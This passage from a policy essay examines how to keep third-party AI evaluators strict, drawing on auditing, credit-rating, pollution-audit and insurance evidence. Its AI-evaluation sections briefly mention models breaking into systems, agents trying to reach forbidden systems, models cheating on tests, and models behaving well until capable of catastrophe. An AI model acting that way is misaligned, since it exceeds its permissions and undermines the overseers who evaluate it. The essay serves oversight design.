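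People who use ratings and certificates don't always want strict evaluators either. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that accurate ratings have "surprisingly few friends", because investors who already own a bond do not want to see it downgraded. A company that has built its customer service around one AI agent may feel the same way about a certificate it relies on.

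The White House accord gives developers little reason to look for a strict auditor, because a private report is worth about the same outside the company whether it is strict or lenient. The main exception is that the company's board may want the truth. A law that required a certificate from any licensed IVO would create similar incentives unless customers or courts could see which IVO was stricter. Demand for strictness is more likely to come from developers that need insurance or sell to banks and hospitals, if those buyers would pay more for a model with a demanding certificate.

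The effect of competition also depends on how much discretion evaluators have. In the emissions data, the effect disappeared for cars that were harder to test dishonestly. AI evaluators currently have a lot of discretion because they choose the prompts, the tools the model may use, and how long to keep trying. Fixed tests would leave less room for leniency, but developers could train their models to pass them.

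New AI evaluators include established accounting firms and start-ups. Like S&P in 1990, a large accounting firm has a known name and other business to protect. A start-up with two clients and enough money for a year is more like the new garages. Cheap vendors of SOC 2 compliance have already competed by promising to finish in days or hours.

Even a newcomer that wants to compete on strictness must first get readers to understand its scale. S&P often gave an insurer a lower grade than A.M. Best did, and a customer who thought the scales were equivalent would have concluded that the insurer had become weaker. Doherty and colleagues therefore consider transparency about standards and past performance crucial for competition to help. An AI evaluator could publish its pass mark, the share of systems it fails and how the systems it passed later behaved. Without such figures, a developer that chose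 the tougher test would have a worse score and little evidence that the test was tougher.

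## Whether lenient evaluators are punished in time

Reputation deters leniency only if an exposed evaluator loses more than it gained from being lenient, and loses it soon enough to matter. The best evidence comes from auditors of company accounts. Their clients pay them, investors rely on their work, and scandals have exposed several of them. After a scandal, researchers can count how many clients left the auditor and check whether the share prices of its other clients fell.

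### Arthur Andersen after Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of accounting fraud. On 10 January 2002, Andersen admitted that its employees had destroyed documents from the Enron audit. In *Shredded Reputation*, Chaney and Philipich (2002) found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell significantly over three days. The average loss across 284 clients was about $37 million, or more than $10 billion in total. Share prices fell further for clients of the Houston office, which had handled Enron. Chaney and Philipich inferred that investors had lost faith in Andersen's audits generally.

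Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, dispute the cause. Oil prices fell sharply over the same days, and Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from other large auditors' clients. Together, these could explain why Andersen's clients did worse than its rivals' clients, and why its Houston clients did worse than its others. The paper also found little sign of an effect on reputation around two other Enron-related events. The $10 billion may therefore mostly reflect the fall in oil prices.

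Clients abandoned Andersen mainly after the government acted. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, cite a study in which 95% of the switches came after prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002. By then Andersen was unlikely to survive, so clients had to leave whatever they thought of its audits. Andersen had already paid $7 million to settle with the SEC over its 1990s audits of Waste Management, and had settled lawsuits over two other failed audits. It reportedly began to lose clients in 2000, so clients may have punished it to some extent before the indictment, but not enough to threaten the firm.

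American share prices are also hard to interpret because investors can sue an auditor when a company it audited collapses. An auditor close to ruin can't pay them, so its clients' shares might fall even if investors trusted the audits as much as before. Researchers therefore turned to Germany, where the law caps auditors' liability, and Japan, where investors hardly ever sued auditors.

### KPMG in Germany and ChuoAoyama in Japan

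Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, studied KPMG's German clients during an accounting scandal at another client, ComROAD. The clients' shares fell by 3% relative to the market at the events that revealed the scandal, and by more at companies that probably most needed a good audit. More clients than usual left KPMG for other auditors that year. But most of those that left were small and had recently gone public, like ComROAD, and Skinner and Srinivasan point out that KPMG may have been getting rid of risky clients.

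In the Japanese case, clients' decisions are easier to separate from the auditor's collapse. ChuoAoyama, an affiliate of PwC, audited the cosmetics company Kanebo, which revealed a fraud in 2004. Kanebo had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Investigators had implicated ChuoAoyama in three earlier accounting frauds. In July 2005 prosecutors searched its offices, and over the next few months they indicted three of its auditors. Almost no clients left. ChuoAoyama had 471 listed clients in the 2004 fiscal year and 469 in the next, which ended in March 2006.

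In May 2006 Japan's financial regulator suspended the firm for two months, although the financial community had expected a modest fine. The firm then lost nearly a quarter of its clients, leaving it with 362. The lost clients include 52 that moved to Aarata, a smaller firm that PwC had set up and described as higher in quality. In most years only about 1% of the clients of Japan's other large auditors switched.

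Japanese audit partners sign reports in their own names, so Skinner and Srinivasan could check whether clients had simply followed their partners to new firms. None of the clients that moved to a rival in 2006 kept a partner who had signed the previous report. Larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave. But 99 clients went without an auditor for two months and then returned to ChuoAoyama. The suspension also made leaving easier, because many clients had to find a temporary auditor anyway. A quarter is therefore probably an overestimate of the share that would have left over reputation alone. ChuoAoyama survived until another client's scandal in December 2006, after which PwC closed it.

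Investors' reaction in Japan is less clear. Skinner and Srinivasan looked at the three days around each of eleven events and found that the clients' shares fell an extra 0.15% a day on average, which was only borderline significant. That could add up to nearly 5% over all those days, but about half of it comes from one event, when PwC sent senior auditors from abroad to fix the firm.

Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, found that news of ChuoAoyama's poor audits lowered the share prices of its clients and, to a lesser extent, those of the other large auditors' clients. Investors evidently trusted all auditors a little less, even though rival auditors gained most of the clients that left ChuoAoyama.

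Lu, Sun and Huang describe the same pattern in China after the property developer Evergrande defaulted in late 2021. PwC had audited Evergrande, but the shares of PwC's other clients did not react significantly to the default. They fell later, as regulators revealed what PwC had done, and the shares of other large auditors' clients fell by less. In September 2024, nearly three years after the default, the authorities fined PwC 441 million yuan and suspended its mainland audit licence for six months.

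### Scandals that do not destroy the auditor

These cases are famous because they were extreme. Ege, Wang and Xu (2025), in *The consequences of reputation-damaging events for Big Four auditors*, collected 110 events between 2007 and 2019 in which the media reported something damaging about Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC in the United States. They found no systematic evidence that investors reacted. The auditors lost clients, but the losses were brief and economically negligible. The losses were larger where clients had more auditors to choose from or could switch more easily, but still small.

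Local offices may suffer more. Acito, Pittman and Truelson found that when a listed company corrects its published accounts, the office that audited them loses an average of 5% of its market share among private companies the following year. CUHK Business School's *Why do clients stay with embroiled audit firms?* reports that around 90% of clients stay with an office after a scandal, because a new auditor would need time to learn the business. Clients that stay publish 5 to 10% more forecasts of their own results, which can offset much of the damage to their share prices. An AI developer with a discredited evaluator could similarly keep it and publish a longer system card.

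In the earlier numerical example, an exposed evaluator lost half its business, and leniency was profitable only if the chance of exposure was below 6%. If the evaluator loses a quarter of its business, roughly what ChuoAoyama lost after its suspension, the threshold rises to 12%. If it loses 5%, the threshold is 60%.

### How BF Borgers grew while failing inspections

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the public regulator of American auditors, inspects a sample of each firm's audits, including those of BF Borgers, a small firm in Colorado. According to PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022), the firm had 80 listed clients in 2019, and 8 of the 9 audits inspectors reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. By 2021 it had 168 clients, and all 10 audits reviewed were deficient. All 11 reviewed in 2022 were also deficient, according to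 Accounting Today's *SEC shuts down auditor BF Borgers*.

Inspectors choose risky audits, so these results overstate the failure rate across all of the firm's work. But other firms did much better under the same regulator. Beyoud, White and Iacone (2024), in *Trump Media's accounting firm has a 100% deficiency rate*, put the industry's 2022 deficiency rate at 40% and report that one person at BF Borgers was responsible for 147 audits.

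Late publication explains some of the growth. The report on the 2021 inspection is dated December 2022 and mostly concerns accounts for 2020, so a company that hired BF Borgers in 2021 could not have read it. But in 2023 the firm still had the eighth-most listed clients in the country. In April 2024 Trump Media, its most valuable client, said it would keep the firm and called articles about the firm's record partisan. Most of the other clients were small companies whose shares did not trade on a major exchange, and they may have wanted an audit mainly because the law required one.

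The SEC took years to stop a large fraud at the audit firm BF Borgers, which it shut down on 3 May 2024. According to SEC (2024), the firm's staff had copied the working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm had 369 clients whose filings between January 2021 and June 2023 relied on its work, and at least 75% of those filings included work that broke the PCAOB's standards. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and to stop practising before the SEC permanently, without admitting or denying the findings.

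The clients then had to find new auditors just as their quarterly reports were due. The SEC gave some of them 25 days on top of the usual five-day extension, according to CFO Brew (2024). An accounting professor quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Media Auditor's End Puts Corporate Clients in Market Void* (2024) said nobody could rely on the firm's past opinions. Up to a quarter of the filings may have rested on proper audits, but the companies that submitted them also lost their auditor.

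Other auditors gained clients when BF Borgers collapsed. Accounting Today's *Collapse of BF Borgers unleashes flood of new SEC audit clients* counts 125 new engagements with the firm's former clients in the second quarter of 2024, many of them at small firms. Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup* (2024) found that 47 auditors had picked up at least one. The reputation argument predicts that customers will move to other evaluators, but these clients moved because the SEC had left them no choice.

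### How S&P won back business

A damaged reputation can also make an evaluator more lenient. Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, studied what S&P did after losing its place in the market for fusion deals, which combine large property loans with many small ones and made up about a third of the market for commercial mortgage securities.

In December 2010 S&P changed how it calculated whether a property's income would cover its loan payments. The new method tended to require a smaller cushion against losses, but S&P's reports to investors still showed figures from the old one. Investors asked about this in July 2011, and S&P withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion deal that was about to close. The withdrawal delayed the deal for weeks and angered issuers and investors. S&P then rated no fusion deals for more than a year. In September 2012 it published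 new criteria that gave its analysts more discretion. Some investors called the criteria lenient, and issuers soon began hiring S&P again.

An earlier draft, *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016), compares S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave the same securities, so differences in the quality of the loans can't explain the result. From 2008 until July 2011, S&P had not disagreed with the other two about any part of a fusion deal. After it returned, its ratings were on average about 0.1 steps higher than theirs, or about 0.2 excluding securities that every agency rated AAA. The gap appeared in large deals and in deals from major issuers, whose business was worth most. In other types of deals, where S&P had kept its business, there was no significant change.

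Relative to its rivals, S&P's share of fusion deals fell by about 70 percentage points during its absence and was still 43 points below its earlier level afterwards, so it regained only some of its business. Baghai and Becker acknowledge that higher ratings may not have caused the recovery, since S&P might also have cut its fees. They also could not show that S&P's ratings were too high, because none of the deals made after 2010 had defaulted when they wrote. S&P's new method might have been better, but that would not easily explain why the change favoured the most valuable clients.

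In January 2015 S&P agreed to pay about $77 million to the SEC and two states over its conduct in this market, and the SEC barred it from rating fusion deals for a year. Issuers had stopped hiring S&P much sooner, within weeks of July 2011, but they did so because a withdrawn rating had stalled a deal. They rehired S&P after it had become more lenient.

### The rating agencies after 2008

The large agencies' failure before the financial crisis was far worse than S&P's error in 2011, but they lost less business in this market because of it. When fusion deals resumed in 2010 after stopping in mid-2008, issuers again hired Moody's, S&P and Fitch to rate them. New agencies also entered, and by the mid-2010s seven or eight were competing to rate structured securities. Baghai and Becker cite research finding that the newcomers gave higher ratings than the established agencies, so issuers that wanted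 an alternative did not necessarily choose a stricter one.

Financial penalties came late. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the US Justice Department and a group of states in 2015, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017. By then, many of the managers who had approved the ratings could have left. The three major agencies survived partly because rules and investment contracts still required ratings, and investors who distrusted all three had few established alternatives.

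### Why AI provides weaker feedback

A company that invents profits often runs out of cash, and its collapse leads people to examine its auditor. An AI system that quietly gives away customers' data may never cause such a visible collapse. Developers also replace models within months. By the time a failure is discovered, the evaluator may have changed its tests and staff, so the failure is weaker evidence about the certificates it issues now. In Japan, China and the United States, regulators with power over auditors drove most clients and investors to react. Most AI evaluators have no such regulator yet.

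Even if every failure were visible, there would be too few certificates to compare evaluators. Suppose 1% of one evaluator's certified systems fail seriously, compared with 3% of another's. A standard formula gives the number of certified systems, n, that each evaluator needs before the difference is likely to show:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.01 and 0.03, n is about 770.

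If five frontier developers each released ten models a year, which is a generous estimate, they would produce 50 a year. Two evaluators sharing them equally would each certify 25 a year, and each would take about 31 years to reach 770.

| What people count | Careful evaluator | Lenient evaluator | Certified systems needed for each | Years at 25 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | 1% | 3% | 770 | 31 |
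| Serious failures, with a much more lenient evaluator | 1% | 10% | 100 | 4 |
| Near misses, if there are ten for every failure | 10% | 30% | 60 | 2.4 |

Customers could act on weaker evidence, but they would often drop the careful evaluator or keep the lenient one. If a customer dropped any evaluator after its first serious failure, then after one year and 25 certificates there would be a 22% chance that the customer had dropped the careful evaluator and a 53% chance that they had dropped the lenient one.

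The wait would be much shorter for ordinary AI agents, because there are far more of them. If businesses demand certificates for agents as they now demand SOC 2 reports, a busy certifier could certify 770 systems within a few years.

Near misses would also help, because they are more common than disasters. In a near miss, an agent might try to reach a forbidden system and be stopped by a filter. The calculation in the table assumes that near misses rise in proportion to serious failures and that everyone counts them equally well. The second assumption is doubtful, since developers that search their logs carefully will find more near misses and look worse than those that don't. Anthropic, for example, missed one of its models' four break-ins when it first searched its records.

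Repeated tests are another source of data. An outsider could run each certified model through 1,000 tasks and count how often it misbehaved. But runs of the same model tend to go wrong for the same reasons, so they do not count as 1,000 separate checks on the evaluator. If the correlation between runs of one model is r, m runs are worth

m / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 runs are worth about 20, and each evaluator would need about 40 certified models instead of 770, or less than two years' work. The cheating rates for the eight models listed earlier from Gray Swan's tracker differ so much that they imply a correlation of about 0.4. If failures clustered that strongly, 1,000 runs would be worth only two or three independent ones, and the wait would still be about twelve years.

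## Changing who appoints and pays the evaluator

If customers need decades to learn which evaluators of frontier models are lenient, the fear of losing customers will do little to keep evaluators strict in the meantime. An alternative is to change how evaluators earn money so that lenient verdicts no longer win them work. The best evidence that this can work comes from an experiment with industrial pollution auditors in India.

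### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's chimney and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the original rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to decertify firms that filed false reports.

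The safeguards did little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010 to test a different arrangement. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly assigned auditors to 233 of them, also chosen at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched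 the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors, and near the end of the experiment the engineers repeated readings at a sample of those plants too.

Auditors chosen by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, including 73% with readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings by auditors the plants chose falsely showed that a plant was within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new rules.

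This made a pass much more informative. Assuming auditors erred only in the plants' favour, a reading within the limit had a 66% chance of being true under the old rules and a 92% chance under the new ones.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants that had not chosen them. So the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. For these firms, knowing who had chosen the auditor would have been more useful to a reader than knowing which firm it was.

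About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

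The regulator's enforcement practices explain this pattern. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit, so only the dirtiest plants had much to fear from an honest audit. Similarly, an accurate audit of an AI developer would change little if nobody acted on it. Under the White House accord, only the company's own board committee is sure to see the findings.

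### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. They also doubt that some parts would work alone. If nobody checked their readings, auditors could take the higher pay and still report dishonestly. Checks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win clients. And an auditor assigned at random can't do honest work if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

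Some evidence suggests that the bonuses had an effect. When they began, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But all of these plants got the bonuses at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have contributed. Tentative evidence suggests that the checks also had an effect of their own. Audit firms whose readings the engineers had recently repeated became more accurate at plants that still chose their own auditors.

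The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, against estimated benefits of $7,300 from cleaner air and water. Duflo and colleagues call these figures far from definitive, partly because they leave out some of the plants' costs of cutting pollution. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have begun colluding with the auditors they checked.

Others could check some of an AI evaluator's work in the same way. If an evaluator says it ran a set of prompts 500 times, somebody else can run them again. But rerunning the tests can't settle whether the evaluator chose the right ones, or whether 3 bad runs in 100 matter. Bonuses would be risky for these judgements, because an evaluator would earn more by agreeing with the checker, even if both had missed the same danger. Random assignment doesn't have this weakness, and because it stops developers from picking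 the most optimistic evaluator, it would help even if every evaluator were honest.

### Bounties and refundable payments

A government could try to save money by paying evaluators only for the unsafe companies they catch. *Both eyes open*, the mathematical model of regulatory markets by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, shows how such bounties can fail.

In the model, the government can't tell careful evaluators from careless ones. A careful evaluator loses one unit of money on each job because good testing is expensive. A careless evaluator breaks even but never detects anything. AI companies see how much effort their evaluator puts in before deciding how safe to be, and some are safe only when the evaluator is careful.

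A careful evaluator finds no violations at a safe company, so it earns no bounty and still loses one unit. Evaluators therefore stop investing in good tests, and the companies become unsafe again. Bounties also tempt evaluators to exaggerate or invent violations.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead, where the government pays every evaluator and takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. The table shows an evaluator's profit when the company acts safely only if it is evaluated carefully, assuming the payment of 1.2 units used in the model's simulations.

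| Scheme | Careful evaluator | Careless evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | −1 | 0 |
| Bounty of 1.2 for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Payment of 1.2, refunded after a miss | +0.2 | 0 |

The refundable payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful work, but this assumes that the government discovers every miss. If it discovers a fraction m of them, a careless evaluator keeps the payment the rest of the time, and careful work pays only if

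g > c / m

where g is the payment and c is the extra cost of careful work. A government that discovers one miss in five would have to pay more than five times the extra cost. The scheme therefore needs a government that can monitor AI companies well by itself, which is the expertise that private evaluators were supposed to supply.

Careful evaluators also have to catch unsafe behavior often enough to deter it. The simulations give them a 60% chance of detecting an unsafe company, and the published version of *Both eyes open* finds that about this rate works best. If the rate is too low, companies stay unsafe even under careful evaluators, who then often have to refund their payments. If it is too high, evaluators also slow down companies whose risks are worth taking. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what rate real evaluators would achieve, and that firms may not want to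 become evaluators if a missed violation could ruin them.

Reputation has the same problem as bounties. If customers trust the evaluators that expose the most violations, an evaluator whose clients have all become safer will look worse than it is. So a published failure rate is a poor guide to strictness unless readers also know how the systems that passed behaved afterward.

### Compulsory liability insurance

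Insurance is like a refundable payment, except that the government doesn't have to look for misses. The insurer collects a premium whether or not anything goes wrong, and pays out when its client owes compensation. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance and having insurers take over the work of IVOs.

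The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could afford to pay claims. Insurers would assess the developers' models, using their own specialists or outside evaluators, and could refuse cover until a developer fixed a problem. A new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights would require a new assessment. An evaluator hired by an insurer would work for a client that loses money if the verdict is too generous and customers if it is too harsh.

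American car insurers already pay for something similar, an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Fire insurers backed the founding in 1894 of Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark is on billions of products. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, so client-paid evaluation might work well for some products. Weil argues that people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it could hurt, so they want honest tests. The victims of an AI cyberattack, however, may never have dealt with the developer.

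Insurers can be lenient too. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, notes that insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but have also underpriced risks to win market share and encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information. Insurance can also make clients less careful because someone else pays for their mistakes, which economists call moral hazard. In Trout's analysis, insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC, which could gain from a law that made cover compulsory.

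An insurer also has no reason to worry about harm its client isn't liable for. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which had suggested that insurance alone could make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, American developers are generally liable only if victims can prove that a well-established precaution would have prevented the harm. New kinds of AI failure may have no such precaution, so compulsory insurance would have little effect on them unless legislators also changed liability law.

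Some insurers are trying to avoid insuring AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains that insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the clients' safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify clients' controls.

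Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, and that they can charge more when a risk is hard to judge. The higher premiums would give developers a financial reason to grant evaluators access. This reply is plausible if insurance is compulsory, because developers could not avoid the insurer's questions by going uninsured.

### Losses that no insurer could pay

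The hardest objection is that some catastrophes would cost more than any private pool of capital could cover. Weil accepts this, citing an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $16 trillion catastrophe, and its insurer would pay at most $50 billion. The expected loss to society is $16 billion a year, but the insurer's share is only $50 million. If better safeguards halved the risk, society would gain $8 billion a year and the insurer $25 million. An insurer that cared only about its own losses would not pay $30 million a year for those safeguards, even though they would be worth more than 250 times that much to society.

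Weil concedes that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so he would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and would hold them liable for false ones. He also argues that the same precautions, including better containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents, often prevent both small and large losses. This is probably right about cyberattacks, which vary widely in size. It is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it is capable of causing a catastrophe, because the insurer might see no small claims beforehand.

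Developers could also insure one another. After an accident at any American nuclear reactor, the operators of every licensed reactor can be required to contribute toward the damages. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would similarly make frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that the responsible company could not afford. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others. They might also form a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

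Trout also favours a mutual. He would have legislators encourage a single specialised insurer that covers a few major developers against catastrophes only, and forbid developers to rely on insurers they own outright. With a single insurer, developers could not switch to a more lenient one. The insurer would also have more reason to pay for research that benefits all of them. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance, where the insurer of a whole neighbourhood gains more from fireproofing a house than the house's owner does.

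Under a mutual, developers would still control their evaluator, but collectively. If six developers owned equal shares, each would bear only a sixth of any loss it caused, but also a sixth of any loss the others caused. Each would therefore have less reason to be careful itself and more reason to insist that the others were. The developers might inspect one another strictly, or they might tacitly agree not to ask one another difficult questions.

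Governments could cover losses beyond that. Trout (2024) proposed a state insurance programme in which developers pay a fee for every large training run, based on its estimated risk. This would make developers pay for risks that no private insurer can carry. But the fee would be only as accurate as the experts' risk estimates, and the experts would lose nothing if they set it too low.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how developers could raise private money through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the investors' money goes towards the losses. If the bonds traded, their price would provide a running estimate of the risk by people with money at stake, much like the credit spreads that Partnoy wanted regulators to use instead of ratings. The bonds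 could cover only as much as investors had put in, and the estimate would apply only to the catastrophe defined in the contract.

### Investor-paid ratings and rotation

Investors once paid all credit rating agencies and still pay a few. Duflo and colleagues cite a study in which Strobl and Xia compared an investor-paid agency's ratings with an issuer-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The two agencies differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, which suggests that the source of payment affected the ratings.

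Customers of AI companies could also pay for evaluations, but each would prefer that someone else pay. If an evaluation costs $2 million and is worth $20,000 to each of 1,000 customers, its total value is ten times its cost, yet no single customer would buy it. An evaluator paid by customers would also have no right to see a developer's internal records. Customer funding therefore suits tests of released models, while insurers are the buyers most likely to pay for deeper evaluations.

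A smaller change would keep the client paying but require the fee in advance. The large credit rating agencies agreed to this with New York's attorney general in 2008. Paying in advance removes the reward for a favorable verdict on the current job, but the evaluator can still hope that a favorable verdict will get it hired again.

Rotation is meant to remove that hope by forcing the client to change evaluators after a few years. Three former SEC chairmen supported mandatory rotation for American auditors in 2002, but it did not become law. In Gujarat, auditors still filed false reports despite a three-year limit, because a plant that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one. Rotation helps much more if someone other than the client picks the replacement.

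It also wastes what evaluators have learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. An evaluator of frontier models may need months to understand a developer's internal tools and monitoring, which change quickly. A nonrenewable term of perhaps three years would let evaluators use that knowledge without needing to please the developer to keep the job.

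### A pooled fund for AI evaluators

The closest AI equivalent of the Gujarat scheme is the common fund proposed in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Leading AI companies would pay into the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust trouble, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would set minimum qualifications for evaluators, rotate them and give them a protected way to report interference.

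Donors currently provide much of the money for independent evaluation. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), the auditing institute AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed to employ 14 people for two years. Its backers included Fathom, AIUC and current and former employees of AI companies. Donors leave evaluators freer than clients do, but they can have their own interests and may stop giving.

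Six developers would contribute between $60 million and $300 million to the proposed fund, enough to run 9 to 46 institutes of AVERI's size for a year. Forty-six institutes would need more than 600 staff, so the fund would run out of qualified people to hire long before it ran out of money.

A pooled fund stops evaluators from competing for any one developer's favour, but developers as a group might still prefer lenient evaluations. If contributions were voluntary, developers could threaten to leave a fund that appointed strict evaluators. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. The fund could also choose a poor evaluator, which would affect every developer instead of one. It should therefore use several evaluators, even if one seems the best.

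### What could work with six developers

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms. Frontier AI has about six developers and a few qualified evaluators, but a pooled fund that appoints the evaluators could still work. Its main benefit comes from not letting developers choose their own evaluators, and that doesn't require a large market.

A small market makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. Koivula and Tlaie note that some evaluators will have come from AI companies and may still hold shares they can't yet sell. Suppose there are four qualified evaluators, and each independently has a 50% chance of a disqualifying tie to any given developer. There would be about a 32% chance that at least one of six developers had no eligible evaluator. The fund might then have to assemble teams from several organisations, excluding only the people with ties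 to the developer.

Repeat checks would also work, because an evaluation contains many tests. If an evaluator invented the results of 10 tests out of 100, a checker who repeated 20 tests chosen at random would have a 90% chance of including at least one of those 10. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the checking could not also audit the plants in the sample. AI evaluators who checked one another might go easy on rivals who would soon be checking them, so a government body such as AISI would be a better choice.

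The case for refundable payments is weaker for frontier AI, because it has fewer than ten developers and governments would struggle to spot what evaluators missed. In *Both eyes open*, reducing the number of AI companies from 50 to 10 weakens the benefits, though reducing the number of evaluators from 50 to 10 makes no difference. Such payments may be more useful for evaluators of ordinary AI agents, which have many makers and fail in more visible ways.

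Insurance also suits that larger market better. An insurer can learn from many small claims against thousands of businesses that use agents, and a single failure won't ruin it. With only six frontier developers to insure, one catastrophe could bankrupt it, and similar models might fail together. Covering ordinary harms would still give an insurer a reason to hire strict evaluators, but the fund would need to appoint evaluators for catastrophic risks whether or not those risks were insurable.

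The signatories of the White House accord could set up such a fund without waiting for a law. Each company is due to hire its own auditor by 31 December 2026, so the fund could most easily take over when those first contracts end.

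## Inspecting, ranking and licensing evaluators

A fund that appoints evaluators still has to decide which ones are good enough. Other industries have tried several ways of dealing with weak evaluators. American inspectors read auditors' files, European governments made medical-device certifiers reapply for their licences, and port authorities publish how often ships approved by each certifier turn out to be dangerous.

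### Inspections of American auditors

Before the Enron scandal, American accounting firms checked one another through peer review. After it, Congress created the PCAOB, the regulator whose inspectors later found so many faults at BF Borgers. They inspect firms every year if they have at least 100 listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. At each firm they choose some audits, read the working papers and publish the share in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. An auditor can lack enough evidence even if the client's accounts were correct.

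Inspectors can detect careless work much sooner by reading an evaluator's files than by waiting for serious failures. Suppose a careful evaluator cuts corners in 10% of its evaluations and a lenient one in 50%. If inspectors read ten files from each and flag any firm that cut corners in at least four, they will flag the lenient evaluator 83% of the time and the careful one about 1% of the time. Customers who waited for serious failures needed about 770 certified systems from each evaluator to tell the two apart. However, inspectors can detect low effort from files much more easily than honest optimism.

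The best evidence that inspections improve audits comes from foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect all of them, but some governments have kept its inspectors out. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors it could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients manipulated reported profits less. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began. Countries that bar foreign inspectors may differ in other ways, but to explain these results, those differences would have had to start affecting audits at about the time inspections began.

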